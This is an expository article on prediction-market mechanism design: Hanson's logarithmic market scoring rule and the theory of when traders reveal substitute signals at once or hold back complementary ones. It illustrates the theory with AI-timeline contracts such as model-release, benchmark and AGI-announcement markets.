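# How quickly prediction markets reveal what experts privately know about AI timelines

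## Prediction markets and questions about AI timelines

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on whether a future event will happen. They bet on elections, wars and interest rates, and on questions about artificial intelligence, such as whether a company will release a certain model by June or whether any system will reach a certain score on a test before the end of the year. An essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026) traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices pool scattered, local knowledge better than any central planner can.

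Prediction markets seem well suited to questions about the pace of AI. The people who build AI systems and the people who watch the field closely each know things that the others do not, and a market could combine their knowledge into one public number. It is much less clear how quickly a market would do this.

### Why a price can stand for a probability

The usual contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a company that lets its employees trade such a contract on whether a product will launch on time. Suppose the contract trades at 60 cents. An engineer who puts the chance of an on-time launch at 70% expects the contract to pay 70 cents on average, so she buys. A manager who puts the chance at 50% sells. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, until nobody with money to spare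 expects to profit from another trade. That is why people read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance.

Reading a contract's price as a probability assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care about their average winnings and not how much those winnings vary. Someone who buys the contract as insurance against the event may pay more than her estimate of its probability would justify.

Calibration is a common check on whether prices can be read as probabilities. About 70% of contracts that trade at 70 cents should pay out. However, a market can pass this test without reflecting what insiders know. If half of a company's products launch late and the market puts the chance of delay at 50% for each, its prices are perfectly calibrated but reflect nothing the employees know about any particular product.

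Ordinary markets, which match each buyer with a seller, also have trouble getting informed people to trade. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson 2003) describes a case in which only one person is informed about an event and everyone else knows that they are not. Nobody will take the other side of that person's bet, so the information never reaches the market. More generally, in a market with no outside money, one person's gain is another's loss, and an offer to sell is itself a reason to suspect that the seller knows something. Chen and colleagues explain that rational, risk-neutral traders who start from the same beliefs would therefore not trade at all, however different their information. Real people do trade, perhaps out of overconfidence or to show off what they know. But a theory of when rational people reveal information needs a market that gives them a reason to trade.

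### Hanson's market scoring rule

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, built such a market from a scoring rule, which is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Weather forecasters have long used scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects her best average score when she states exactly what she believes. One proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, a forecast of 50% scores −1 whether or not the event happens. A forecast of 80% scores −0.32 if the event happens and −2.32 if it does not. A forecast made with complete certainty scores 0 if it is right and minus infinity if it is wrong.

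A scoring rule gets a forecast out of one person. Put the same question to ten people and it yields ten forecasts, with no agreed way to merge them. Hanson's answer was to have everyone share a single rule, in turn:

1. A sponsor, who wants the forecast and will pay for it, posts an opening probability.
2. Anyone may at any time replace the posted probability *p* with a new one, *q*.
3. Once the outcome is known, that trader receives *S*(*q*, outcome) − *S*(*p*, outcome), where *S* is the scoring rule.

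Each trader collects the score of her own forecast and pays the score of the forecast she replaced, so she profits if she improved on it and loses money if she made it worse.

If the posted probability is 50% and a trader believes the true chance is 80%, she can expect the following results from three different moves, measured in points of the logarithmic score.

| She moves the probability to | Payoff if the event happens | Payoff if it does not | Average payoff, given her belief of 80% |
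|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.49 | −0.74 | +0.24 |
| 80% | +0.68 | −1.32 | +0.28 |
| 90% | +0.85 | −2.32 | +0.21 |

She can expect to earn the most by reporting the probability she actually believes. A more cautious number would reduce her expected winnings, and an exaggerated one would lose her too much money in the one case out of five where the event doesn't happen.

A second trader then moves the probability from 80% down to 60%. He loses 0.42 points if the event happens and gains 1 if it does not. Together, the two traders receive +0.26 if the event happens and −0.32 if it does not, exactly what a single trader would have received for moving from 50% to 60%. The score of the 80% forecast cancels because the first trader gained it and the second lost it. The same cancellation occurs however many trades there are, so the sponsor pays only the score of the last forecast minus the score of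 the opening one.

This limits the sponsor's loss. Starting from 50%, the sponsor loses at most 1 point, which happens when the final forecast is certain and right. A multiplier, which Hanson writes as *b*, converts points into money, so at $10,000 a point the sponsor can lose at most $10,000. For a question with *n* possible outcomes and an opening forecast that gives each an equal chance, the limit is *b* log *n*.

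*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) also shows that a sponsor who opens with her honest beliefs can expect to pay at most *b* times the entropy of that opening forecast. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, it is 1 at even odds, 0.72 at odds of 80 to 20, and 0 when the answer is certain. The trader in the table expected to earn 0.28 points, which is the drop from 1 to 0.72. Traders therefore earn money under the logarithmic score by reducing uncertainty, and the same accounting later gives each piece of information a definite value.

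Traders don't need to think in scores. Chen and colleagues point out that the sponsor can run the same mechanism as an automatic dealer in $1 contracts, so that moving the probability to 80% means buying the contract until its price reaches 80 cents. Unlike in an ordinary market, the sponsor puts in money, which gives informed people a reason to trade even when they know that everyone else is rational too.

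### What traders know

The theory describes knowledge in Bayesian terms. A prior is the probability that everyone assigns before receiving any private information. A private signal is information about the outcome that only one trader has. A posterior is the probability that a trader assigns after updating the prior on what she has learned.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a factory that has made a batch of products from either good or poor materials. A product made from good materials has a 1% chance of breaking in its first month, and one made from poor materials has a 10% chance. Each buyer sees only whether her own product breaks. Suppose buyers start with a 50% probability that the materials are poor. A buyer whose product breaks should raise that probability to about 91%, because a break is ten times as likely with poor materials. A buyer whose product survives should lower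 it only slightly, to about 48%. If two buyers both saw a break and could share that information, they would arrive at 99%.

The two buyers' signals in this example are conditionally independent, which matters a good deal for how people trade. Once someone knows the outcome, learning one signal doesn't help her predict the other. If she knows the materials were poor, she puts the chance that the next product breaks at 10%, whether or not another has broken. If she doesn't know about the materials, one break raises her estimate of the chance of a second from 5.5% to about 9.2%, because poor materials now seem more likely.

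Votes, by contrast, are independent before the result is known and dependent afterwards. If three people vote independently between two candidates, knowing one vote doesn't help anyone guess another. But someone who learns that candidate A won and that the first voter chose B can infer that the other two chose A. Chen and colleagues use this contrast to separate situations where the truth is already settled and leaves evidence for people to find, as with the materials in the batch, from situations where what people privately know produces the outcome, as in a vote.

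The prior, the possible signals, and how the signals relate to the outcome and to each other make up the information structure, formally the joint probability distribution of the outcome and all the traders' signals. The theory makes the strong assumption that every trader knows this distribution, though not which signals the others received. A trader who sees the price jump can therefore work out what sort of news would have made somebody move it.

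### Trading once and trading repeatedly

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, treat the market as a game. Each trader receives a private signal, the traders take turns in a fixed order, and Hanson's formula determines what each trader earns. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each trader, such that no trader can expect to gain by changing only her own.

Someone who trades only once does best by reporting her true belief. Her payoff is the score of her forecast minus the score of the one she found, which she cannot influence. She can therefore only try to improve her own score, and a proper scoring rule makes honesty the best way to do that. The same argument applies to the last trade of someone who has traded many times, since she can no longer change her earlier profits. Chen and Waggoner conclude that in every equilibrium each trader reports truthfully at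 her final opportunity.

Incentives are different for earlier trades. Suppose Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. Bob sees Alice's first trade before making his own, and his trade sets the probability against which the market will score her second. This gives Alice a reason to care about what Bob believes.

In an extreme case, Alice knows for certain that the event will happen, and the posted probability is 50%. If she moves it straight to 100%, she earns 1 point. Suppose she instead lowers it to 40%, losing 0.32 points, and Bob takes this for bad news and lowers it to 20%. Alice then moves it to 100% and earns 2.32 points. She finishes with 2 points, and the extra point comes from Bob, who loses 1. Chen and colleagues call this bluffing. Bob will be less trusting if he understands the game, and whether bluffing survives in equilibrium depends on the information structure. Alice can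 also wait for Bob to reveal his signal and then trade on both signals.

In a note to his 2003 paper, Hanson concedes that his argument for honest reporting leaves out a trader's influence on later reports. He adds that if traders ever reach a point where they expect no further changes, the posted probability should be the one each of them would honestly give. This offers some reassurance about the final price, but doesn't establish how long the market takes to reach it.

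### Three kinds of AI timeline question

An AI timeline question is a forecasting question about when AI will reach a stated milestone, or whether it will do so by a given date. Kalshi, a US exchange for event contracts, lists several kinds, which differ in what a well-informed trader would need to know.

The narrowest questions concern the release date of a model. A contract under Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* terms pays $1 if a named organization releases a named model to the public before a stated date. A closed beta does not count, but a release to only some paying members does. The exchange settles the question from the organization's own releases, so the people best placed to forecast the answer may also be helping to decide it.

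Other contracts concern a score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems. Kalshi is overseen by a federal agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which keeps a register of such products. The register, *Designated Contract Market Products* (2025), includes a March 2025 entry for a contract on whether any AI model will score above a given level on ARC AGI 2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, before a given date. Kalshi has similar terms for a model's Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons between models. No single company controls the outcome of these contracts, so a trader needs some idea of what many laboratories can do and how hard the remaining puzzles are.

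The broadest questions are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks, or a milestone of similar scale. The cryptocurrency wallet company Solflare offers a version of Kalshi's contract, *When will any company achieve AGI?*, that pays if any company officially announces before the stated date that it has achieved AGI. Describing a system as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" does not count. Because the contract depends on an announcement, a trader who knew the technology perfectly could still lose money by misjudging what companies would say. A company could build AGI without calling it that, or claim AGI too early. Another Kalshi filing covers an older kind of milestone, with a contract on whether the futurist Ray Kurzweil will win his prediction that an AI will pass the Turing test by 2029.

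A single yes-or-no contract gives little information about timing, but several with different dates together form a timeline. When the Solflare page showed 64% for an announcement before 2029 and 71% for one before 2030, the implied chance of an announcement during 2029 was about 7%.

Some traders could have information that the market price does not reflect. The Information, a technology news outlet, has reported that companies are scrambling to stop their employees from using confidential information to bet on these markets. Such information is likely to be spread across several people. Before a model's release, an engineer may know that training has finished, a tester may know that the model failed a safety check, and someone at a supplier may know that the company has booked extra computing capacity for May. None of them can date the release with much confidence, but a person who knew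 all three facts could do better. The pooled forecast is the probability that such a person would give.

The question is when the market price comes to equal that forecast. Chen and Waggoner called the general question of when and how markets aggregate information the main open question about strategic play in prediction markets. Their answer is that traders hurry to reveal what they know when each piece of information is worth less to a trader who already has the others, and wait when it is worth more. This matters for AI timelines because a price that takes in the last piece of information on the eve of a release comes too late for anyone who needed to prepare.

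## When a second signal is worth less, and when more

Chen and Waggoner define the value of a piece of information precisely enough that anyone who knows the information structure and the scoring rule can calculate whether other people's information raises or lowers it.

### The value of one signal

The calculation starts from a function *G*. If a forecaster believes that the probability of an event is *q* and reports it honestly, *G*(*q*) is the score she expects on average. Under the logarithmic score,

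*G*(*q*) = *q* log *q* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *q*).

This is entropy with the sign reversed. With base-2 logarithms, its graph is a U-shaped curve that falls from 0 at certainty to −1 at 50%, where the forecaster expects her worst score.

Before she sees a signal *A*, she doesn't know which posterior it will lead her to. She can still work out the score she should expect once she has seen it:

*V*(*A*) = E[*G*(posterior after *A*)],

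where E stands for the average over the possible posteriors, each weighted by its probability. Without a signal she only has the prior, so *V*(nothing) is *G*(prior). The signal is worth the difference, *V*(*A*) − *V*(nothing), which is also what a trader with that signal expects to earn if she is the first to trade in Hanson's market and reports truthfully.

Suppose everyone starts out giving a lab a 50% chance of reaching a milestone this year. Alice works at the lab and has seen the result of a test that is right 80% of the time. She moves to 80% if the result was good and to 20% if it was bad. *G* is −0.722 in both cases, so *V*(*A*) is −0.722. Her signal is worth −0.722 − (−1) = 0.278 points, which are usually called bits when the score is logarithmic to base 2.

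A signal's expected value is never negative. The possible posteriors average out to the prior, and on a U-shaped curve the average height at the posteriors is at least the height at the prior. A particular piece of news can still leave a forecaster less certain than before, as an example below shows.

Chen and Waggoner define *V* for decisions as well as forecasts. A commuter who checks a barometer before deciding whether to take an umbrella will do better on average than one who doesn't, and the improvement is the reading's value to her. They also prove that every decision problem has a matching proper scoring rule under which each signal has the same value as in the decision problem, so they can treat the commuter and a market trader in the same way.

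### Adding a second signal

Bob also works at the lab and has seen a different test. It is also right 80% of the time, and the two results are conditionally independent. For someone who already knows Alice's result, there is a 68% chance that Bob's agrees, which would move the probability to 94% or 6%, and a 32% chance that it conflicts, which would return the probability to 50%. Bob's result adds 0.182 bits on average, compared with the 0.278 bits that either result provides to someone who knows neither.

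Now suppose instead that the milestone requires both enough computing power and a method that works. Each has a 50% chance of being in place, independently of the other, so everyone starts at 25%. Alice knows whether the lab has the compute, and Bob knows whether the method works. Alice's signal moves the probability to either 0 or 50% and is worth 0.311 bits. Bob's signal would be worth the same on its own, but after Alice's it settles the question and adds 0.500 bits.

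The noisy tests are substitutes, and compute and method are complements. In general, *A* and *B* are substitutes if

*V*(*A* and *B*) − *V*(*A*) ≤ *V*(*B*) − *V*(nothing),

and complements if the inequality runs the other way. The left side is what *B* adds for someone who knows *A*, and the right side is what it adds for someone who knows nothing. Swapping *A* and *B* gives the same condition, so if Alice's signal makes Bob's less valuable, Bob's makes hers less valuable by the same amount. With more than two signals, the definition compares what a signal adds to a smaller collection with what it adds to a larger one that contains it.

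Economists have long used the terms "substitutes" and "complements" for goods. Waggoner (2016), in *Acquiring and Aggregating Information from Strategic Sources*, gives the example of a buyer of running shoes. A second pair in the same size is worth less to her than the first, but she will pay much more for a right shoe if she already has the left one.

If Alice and Bob have read the same test report, whoever speaks second adds nothing. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) describes the opposite extreme, in which Alice and Bob each see one fair coin flip and the question is whether the two flips differ. Either flip alone leaves the probability at 50%, but the two together give the answer for certain. Computer scientists call this an exclusive-or, or XOR.

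Two experts' forecasts alone don't show how much the second expert's signal adds to the first. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman imagines a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Two experts have each seen one flip come up heads, so both put the chance of heads on the next flip at two-thirds. If they saw the same flip, the pooled forecast is also two-thirds. If they saw different flips, it is three-quarters. An outsider who hears only the two forecasts can't tell which pooled forecast is right without knowing whether the experts saw the same flip.

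The definitions also average over what the signals might turn out to be. In the compute-and-method example, Bob's signal is worth a full bit to someone who has learned that the lab has the compute, because the probability is then 50% and Bob's signal settles it. It is worth nothing to someone who has learned that the lab doesn't have the compute. The average is 0.500 bits, so the signals count as complements even though Bob's signal becomes useless when Alice's is bad news. Chen and Waggoner use the stricter term "pointwise" substitutes for signals whose value never rises, whatever the earlier signals turned out to be.

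### Uncertainty removed and distance moved

Chen and Waggoner show that two other descriptions of substitutes are equivalent to this one.

One of them uses entropy. Under the logarithmic score, a signal is worth the entropy it removes on average. Substitutes therefore remove less entropy when someone already knows the other signals, and complements remove more. The table gives the figures for both examples, rounded to three decimal places.

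| Average uncertainty, in bits | Noisy tests | Compute and method |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.000 | 0.811 |
| After Alice's signal | 0.722 | 0.500 |
| After both signals | 0.539 | 0 |
| Alice's signal removes | 0.278 | 0.311 |
| Bob's signal then removes | 0.182 | 0.500 |

The 0.500 in the right-hand column is an average of two cases. Good news about compute raises the probability from 25% to 50%, which increases the uncertainty from 0.811 to 1, while bad news reduces the uncertainty to zero.

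The other description uses how far beliefs move. When someone adopts a better-informed belief, the Bregman divergence between her old and new beliefs is the number of points she would expect to lose, judged by the new belief, if she kept reporting the old one. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* explains why this equals the value of the new information. The divergence depends on the scoring rule. For the logarithmic score, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory. For the quadratic score, which penalizes a forecast by the square of its error, it is proportional to the square of the change in probability.

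Unlike an everyday distance, it depends on the direction of the move. Under the logarithmic score, a move from 50% to 80% measures 0.278, while a move from 80% to 50% measures 0.322. Averaging these distances gives the same values as before. After Alice's good result in the noisy-test example, Bob's result either moves the probability from 80% to 94%, a distance of 0.117, or returns it to 50%, a distance of 0.322. Weighted by their chances of 68% and 32%, the average is 0.182.

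In the compute-and-method example, Alice's good news moves the probability from 25% to 50%, a change of 0.208 bits. Bob's signal then moves it to 0 or 100%, a change of a full bit. So a signal is a substitute if it moves beliefs less when people already know more, and a complement if it moves them further. Frankel and Kamenica (2019) connect this movement in beliefs to uncertainty in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*. They prove that if a measure of uncertainty and a measure of information come from the same decision problem, the expected fall in uncertainty always equals the expected amount of information.

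### Parts of a signal

So far we have assumed that a person knows either all of Alice's signal or none of it. But someone might learn only part of it, and Chen and Waggoner define three strengths of substitutes, depending on which parts of a signal the definition takes into account.

- **Weak** substitutes have falling value when someone learns whole signals, one after another.
- **Moderate** substitutes must also pass the test for any fixed summary of a signal. Someone might learn whether a barometer reads above or below 30, for instance, but not the exact reading.
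- **Strong** substitutes must pass it for randomized summaries as well, such as a barometer reading with random noise added, or a yes-or-no answer that is sometimes deliberately wrong.

The moderate and strong versions require that if someone knows any permitted part of Alice's signal, learning the rest never makes Bob's signal more valuable. Complements come in the same three strengths, with the inequality reversed. Each step only adds conditions, so every strong substitute is also moderate, and every moderate one is also weak. Chen and Waggoner call signals "strict" substitutes if their value falls rather than staying level, and "strict" complements if it rises.

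Chen and Waggoner give an example that passes the weak test but fails the moderate one. A forecaster has to guess two fair coin flips. Alice and Bob have both seen the first flip. For the second, each holds half of an exclusive-or puzzle, and neither half is useful alone. A correct guess earns 1.1 points on the first flip and 1 point on the second.

With no information, the forecaster has an even chance on each flip. Alice's whole signal gives the forecaster the first flip for certain, which is worth 0.55. Bob's signal then supplies the remaining information, which is worth 0.50. The second signal is worth less than the first, so the two are weak substitutes. But Bob's signal has a very different value for someone who knows only part of Alice's.

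| What the forecaster knows of Alice's signal | What Bob's signal adds, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 |
| Only the first flip | 0 |
| Only her half of the puzzle | 1.05 |
| Both | 0.50 |

If the forecaster knows the first flip and then learns Alice's half of the puzzle, the value of Bob's signal rises from 0 to 0.50, which can't happen with moderate substitutes. The signals are only weak substitutes, and they would be weak complements if the extra tenth of a point went to the second flip instead of the first. Chen and Waggoner point out that someone selling Bob's information could make it either a substitute or a complement by hiding one part of it.

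Something like this could easily happen inside an AI company. Two employees might both know the planned release month of a model, while each knows a different half of what will determine its benchmark scores. A contract that depended on both the release month and the scores would mix information they share with information split between them.

In the running examples, suppose Alice gives the true answer with probability 80% and the opposite answer otherwise, rather than revealing what she knows outright. The next table shows what Bob's signal is then worth.

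| What someone knows of Alice's signal | Bob's test result, in bits | Bob's knowledge of the method, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.278 | 0.311 |
| Her unreliable answer | 0.244 | 0.359 |
| Everything | 0.182 | 0.500 |

As more of Alice's signal is revealed, Bob's test result becomes less valuable, while his knowledge of the method becomes more valuable. Chen and Waggoner's general theorems imply that this holds however Alice's signal is blurred. Under the logarithmic score, the noisy tests are therefore strong substitutes, and compute and method are strong complements.

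Markets require the strong definition because traders can choose how much to reveal. Waggoner compares two cases. If Alice can trade only once, and chooses whether to go before or after Bob, the weak definition is enough because she only has to compare the value of her whole signal in each position. If she can trade both before and after him, she has many more options, such as moving the price only part of the way to what she believes, or deciding at random whether to move it at all. Anyone who knows her strategy and sees her trade then learns some randomized part of her signal, so the relevant value of Bob's signal is its value to someone who already knows that part.

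In the coin example, Alice could reveal the first flip and keep her half of the puzzle to herself. Bob's signal would then add nothing, although it would have added 0.50 if she had revealed everything. A definition that covered only whole signals would leave out this case, so it couldn't support a general prediction about how she will trade.

### Why the scoring rule matters

Chen and Waggoner knew of only one earlier attempt to define informational substitutes and complements. In *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013) call two signals substitutes if, in every decision a person might face, each is less valuable when the other is available, and complements if each is more valuable. This definition is appealing because it depends only on how the signals relate to the outcome, so a pair that qualifies as either does so for everyone.

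Few pairs qualify. Chen and Waggoner give the example of temperature and dew point, the temperature at which moisture in the air begins to condense. Rain is likely when the two are close together, so someone deciding whether to take an umbrella wants both, and they are complements. For someone deciding how warmly to dress, either one gives a fair idea of how the air will feel, so they are substitutes. The definition of Börgers and colleagues doesn't classify such a pair as either. It also deals only with whole signals, so it misses the problem in the coin example. Chen and Waggoner still compare marginal values, but for one decision problem at a time. They do so with good reason, since they prove that signals can be moderate substitutes in every decision problem only if each alone already reveals everything they reveal together.

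In a prediction market, the scoring rule takes the place of the decision problem, and changing the rule can change whether two signals are substitutes or complements. Chen and Waggoner consider two tests that are each right 80% of the time, as before, but with a prior of 90%. Under the logarithmic score, one result is worth 0.105 and the other then adds 0.085, so they are substitutes. Under the quadratic score, one result is worth 0.030 and the other then adds 0.038, so Alice's and Bob's signals are complements even though their information is the same.

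With a prior as strong as 90%, one bad result lowers the probability only to 69%, while two lower it to 36%. The quadratic score squares each change in percentage points, so it gives a lot of weight to the rare large fall after two bad results. The logarithmic score gives relatively more weight to changes close to certainty, such as the common move from 90% to 97% after one good result.

The people who use a forecast may also value information differently from the people who trade on it. In the example of noisy tests with a prior of 50%, suppose a company is considering a product that will earn $1 million if the lab reaches its milestone and lose $9 million if it doesn't. The company should go ahead only if the probability is above 90%. Alice's result can raise it only to 80%, so by itself it is worth nothing to the company. Two good results raise the probability to 94%, so access to both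 tests is worth $140,000 before the results are known. The tests are therefore complements for the company, although they are substitutes for traders paid by the logarithmic score. The timing of trades depends on the traders' payoffs, not the company's.

*All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves a general result about choices among a few possible actions, like the company's. If nothing one source could reveal would change the best action, consulting it can't make another source less valuable, so the two can't be substitutes. This is why Alice's result, which is useless to the company on its own, doesn't reduce the value of Bob's.

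Whether a second signal is worth more or less also depends on the decision-maker's starting belief. Shah and colleagues vary only that belief in a choice among three actions, with two sources of fixed reliability. From one starting belief, a source that is worth nothing alone raises the value of the other from 0.068 to 0.085. From another, each source is worth 2.5 alone and only 0.09 after the other. Their theorem relies on *G* having straight stretches where the best action stays the same. The logarithmic score has no such stretches, because any change in a forecaster's belief changes the forecast she should report.

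## Why traders reveal substitutes at once and hold back complements

A trader can choose when to reveal information only if they can trade both before and after someone else. The smallest market that allows this has two traders and three trades, with Alice trading first, then Bob, then Alice again. Most of the theory builds on this game.

### Alice, Bob and Alice again

Alice and Bob each receive a private signal, and the market opens at the prior. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. Bob has only one trade, so he reports his true belief, which combines his own signal with whatever he inferred from Alice's first trade. Alice works out Bob's signal from his trade, so she now knows both. Her second trade is her last, so she reports honestly too. The market therefore closes at the pooled forecast, whatever she did at the start.

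This fixes how much the two of them can expect to earn together. Under Hanson's rule the scores of the intermediate forecasts cancel, so their combined expected profit is

*V*(*A* and *B*) − *V*(nothing).

The total is 0.461 bits for the two noisy tests and 0.811 bits for compute and method. Alice can't change the total, only how she and Bob divide it, so she wants her first trade to leave his signal worth as little as possible.

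The table shows what each of them can expect to earn if Alice starts by revealing everything, by giving an answer that is right only 80% of the time, or by leaving the price alone.

| What Alice's first trade reveals | Noisy tests: Bob | Noisy tests: Alice | Compute and method: Bob | Compute and method: Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her whole signal | 0.182 | 0.278 | 0.500 | 0.311 |
| An unreliable answer | 0.244 | 0.216 | 0.359 | 0.452 |
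| Nothing | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.311 | 0.500 |

With the noisy tests, Alice speaks first because that earns her 0.278, while waiting earns 0.182. With compute and method, she waits because that earns her 0.500, while speaking first earns 0.311. In both cases, giving the unreliable answer earns her an amount between those two payoffs.

In the second case, suppose Alice knows about the compute and leaves the price at 25%. If the method doesn't work, Bob lowers the price to 0 and she earns nothing. If it does work, he raises the price to 50%, and she can then move it to 0 or 100%, earning one bit either way. The method works half the time, so she expects to earn 0.500 bits. If she had traded first, Bob would have made the decisive trade and collected the larger reward.

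The table assumes that Bob knows how much Alice's first trade reveals. Gao, Zhang and Chen, in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* (2013), show why the possibility of surprising him only strengthens the result. Suppose Bob expects Alice to wait in the noisy-test example, but she reveals her signal instead. If Bob misreads her trade, his forecast will be worse on average than if he had understood it, so he will earn no more than the 0.182 in the table. The total is fixed, so Alice will earn at least 0.278. She therefore gains by abandoning the plan Bob expected, and waiting can't be part of an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, in any equilibrium, Alice's first trade must be one that earns her the most when Bob understands it.

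### How much the signals reveal about each other

Under the logarithmic score, a short formula gives Alice's gain from going first. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) derives it from mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *I*(*A*; *B*) is the mutual information between Alice's and Bob's signals, and *I*(*A*; *B* | *W*) is the same quantity once the outcome *W* is known.

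A trader's expected profit is the mutual information between the outcome and the signal she reveals, given what earlier trades have already revealed. Alice therefore earns *I*(*A*; *W*) if she speaks first and *I*(*A*; *W* | *B*) if she waits. A standard identity gives the difference:

*I*(*A*; *W*) − *I*(*A*; *W* | *B*) = *I*(*A*; *B*) − *I*(*A*; *B* | *W*).

So Alice should speak first if the two signals reveal more about each other before the outcome is known than afterwards, and wait if they reveal less.

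The two noisy tests are conditionally independent, so the last term is zero. Before the outcome is known, their results agree 68% of the time, and one gives 0.096 bits of information about the other, which is the difference between 0.278 and 0.182. Compute and method are independent at the start, so *I*(*A*; *B*) is zero for them. But someone who knows that the lab missed its milestone, and then learns that it had the compute, can infer that the method failed. Once the outcome is known, the two signals share 0.189 bits on average, which is what Alice gains by waiting.

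The formula compares revealing everything with revealing nothing. Kong and Schoenebeck extend the comparison to plans in which Alice first reveals only part of her signal by showing that partial disclosure preserves either kind of independence. If the signals were conditionally independent before Alice's hint, they still are after it, so the same comparison applies to the rest of her signal. The proof assumes that traders may withhold information but do not deliberately mislead each other. It also relies on mutual information being symmetric, and the corresponding quantity under other scoring rules need not be.

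### The first results

Researchers studied markets with these two kinds of independence before Chen and Waggoner published their definitions of substitutes and complements. In *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets* (2007), Chen, Reeves and colleagues showed that traders can sometimes profit by hiding information or lying about it, and asked which information structures make them trade straightforwardly. In a fuller 2010 paper, Chen and colleagues answered this for conditionally independent signals. If every signal changes the probability, and a trader's different signals lead her to different probabilities, then in the only equilibrium of the Alice-Bob-Alice game, Alice reports honestly at her first trade and has nothing to add at her second.

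They also studied a version in which each person trades once and Alice, having seen her signal, chooses who goes first. In the equilibrium they found, her choice reveals nothing about her signal. If the signals are conditionally independent, she always chooses to go first. If they are independent and the market opens at the prior, she always sends Bob first.

The argument for the small market also works for larger ones. If Alice trades in January and again in June, she can treat everyone who trades in between as a single trader who holds all their signals. When the individual signals are conditionally independent of hers, the combined signal is too, so she has no reason to hold anything back in January. Chen and colleagues apply this argument repeatedly, starting from the end of the market, to cover any finite number of traders and trades.

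They proved that when signals are independent and anyone trades more than once, honest reporting at the first opportunity is not an equilibrium. They did not determine what traders would do instead, or whether an equilibrium exists. Gao and colleagues settled this for markets with a fixed number of trades. In every equilibrium of the Alice-Bob-Alice game with independent signals, Alice's first trade reveals nothing.

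Proving that such an equilibrium exists requires specifying how Bob would react to any price Alice might post, including prices she never posts in equilibrium. In the proof, Bob multiplies the odds he finds by the factor by which his own signal would have changed the prior odds. He stops at the most extreme forecast that any of Alice's possible signals could justify. If Alice pushes the price up, Bob partly follows her, but never far enough to make the push worthwhile for her.

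Traders may still hurry when their signals are dependent both before and after the outcome is known, as they are in many information structures. Gao and colleagues give an example of this kind in which honest reporting at the first trade is an equilibrium. The two signals share about 0.022 bits before the outcome is known and 0.002 bits afterwards, so going first is more profitable by Kong and Schoenebeck's formula. This suggests that whether traders hurry depends on which dependence is larger, and a definition based on the value of information can capture that directly.

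### Chen and Waggoner's four theorems

Chen and Waggoner replaced the two special cases with the general definitions of substitutes and complements. They proved four theorems, all for distinguishable signals, meaning that different signals always lead to different probabilities.

1. If the signals are strict, strong substitutes, every Bayes-Nash equilibrium is one of immediate revelation, whatever the order of trading.
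2. If the signals are not strong substitutes, there is a trading order for which no perfect Bayesian equilibrium is one of immediate revelation.
3. If the signals are strict, strong complements, every perfect Bayesian equilibrium is one of full delay, whatever the order of trading.
4. If the signals are not strong complements, there is a set of traders and a trading order for which no perfect Bayesian equilibrium is one of full delay.

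A Bayes-Nash equilibrium requires each trader's whole plan to be the best response to everyone else's, judged before trading begins. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium also requires each trader to act in her own interest after every possible sequence of trades, including those nobody expects, and to update her beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Every perfect Bayesian equilibrium is also a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, so a result about all Bayes-Nash equilibria applies to perfect Bayesian equilibria too.

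The theorems apply to any strictly proper scoring rule, as long as the same rule determines whether the signals are substitutes. For example, with the two tests and a prior of 90%, Alice earns more by speaking first under the logarithmic score, but more by waiting under the quadratic score. The sponsor would therefore give her a reason to keep quiet just by choosing the quadratic score.

The first and third theorems describe what any equilibrium must look like, but they don't prove that one exists. The constructions for conditionally independent and independent signals remain useful for showing existence. The second and fourth theorems guarantee that some order of trading breaks the pattern, but not that every order does. For example, if Alice and Bob each trade once, both will be honest whatever their signals are.

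### Why substitutes come out at once

Chen and Waggoner have to define immediate revelation slightly loosely. They order traders by when each first gets a chance to trade. Each trader must report honestly at some point before the next trader's first chance, and the last must do so before the market closes.

This looseness arises because a trader sometimes gains nothing by hurrying. Suppose the order is Alice, Bob, Alice, Bob, Carol. Once Alice has revealed her signal, Bob loses nothing by waiting for his second trade, because nobody will reveal anything new before then. He only has to reveal his signal before Carol trades. Carol arrives last, so if she had several trades, she could wait until the final one to reveal hers. So even in the best case, the theorem allows for a delay by the last trader to enter the market, although she gains nothing from it.

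The proof works backwards from the last trade, where honesty is always best. Take some earlier trade of Alice's, and suppose that at this trade she reveals only a part *P* of her signal *A*, and that at her next trade she will reveal the rest. In the meantime other traders reveal information *O*. If Alice reveals the rest of her signal now, it earns her

*V*(*A*) − *V*(*P*).

If she waits until her next trade, it earns her

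*V*(*A* and *O*) − *V*(*P* and *O*).

Both values also depend on what earlier traders have revealed. If the signals are strict, strong substitutes, the second amount is smaller, because the others' information makes the rest of Alice's signal less valuable. She would do better to reveal everything now and never trade again, so a plan that holds something back while others are still to trade can't be part of an equilibrium. The same argument applies at every trade, so we can work backwards to the first.

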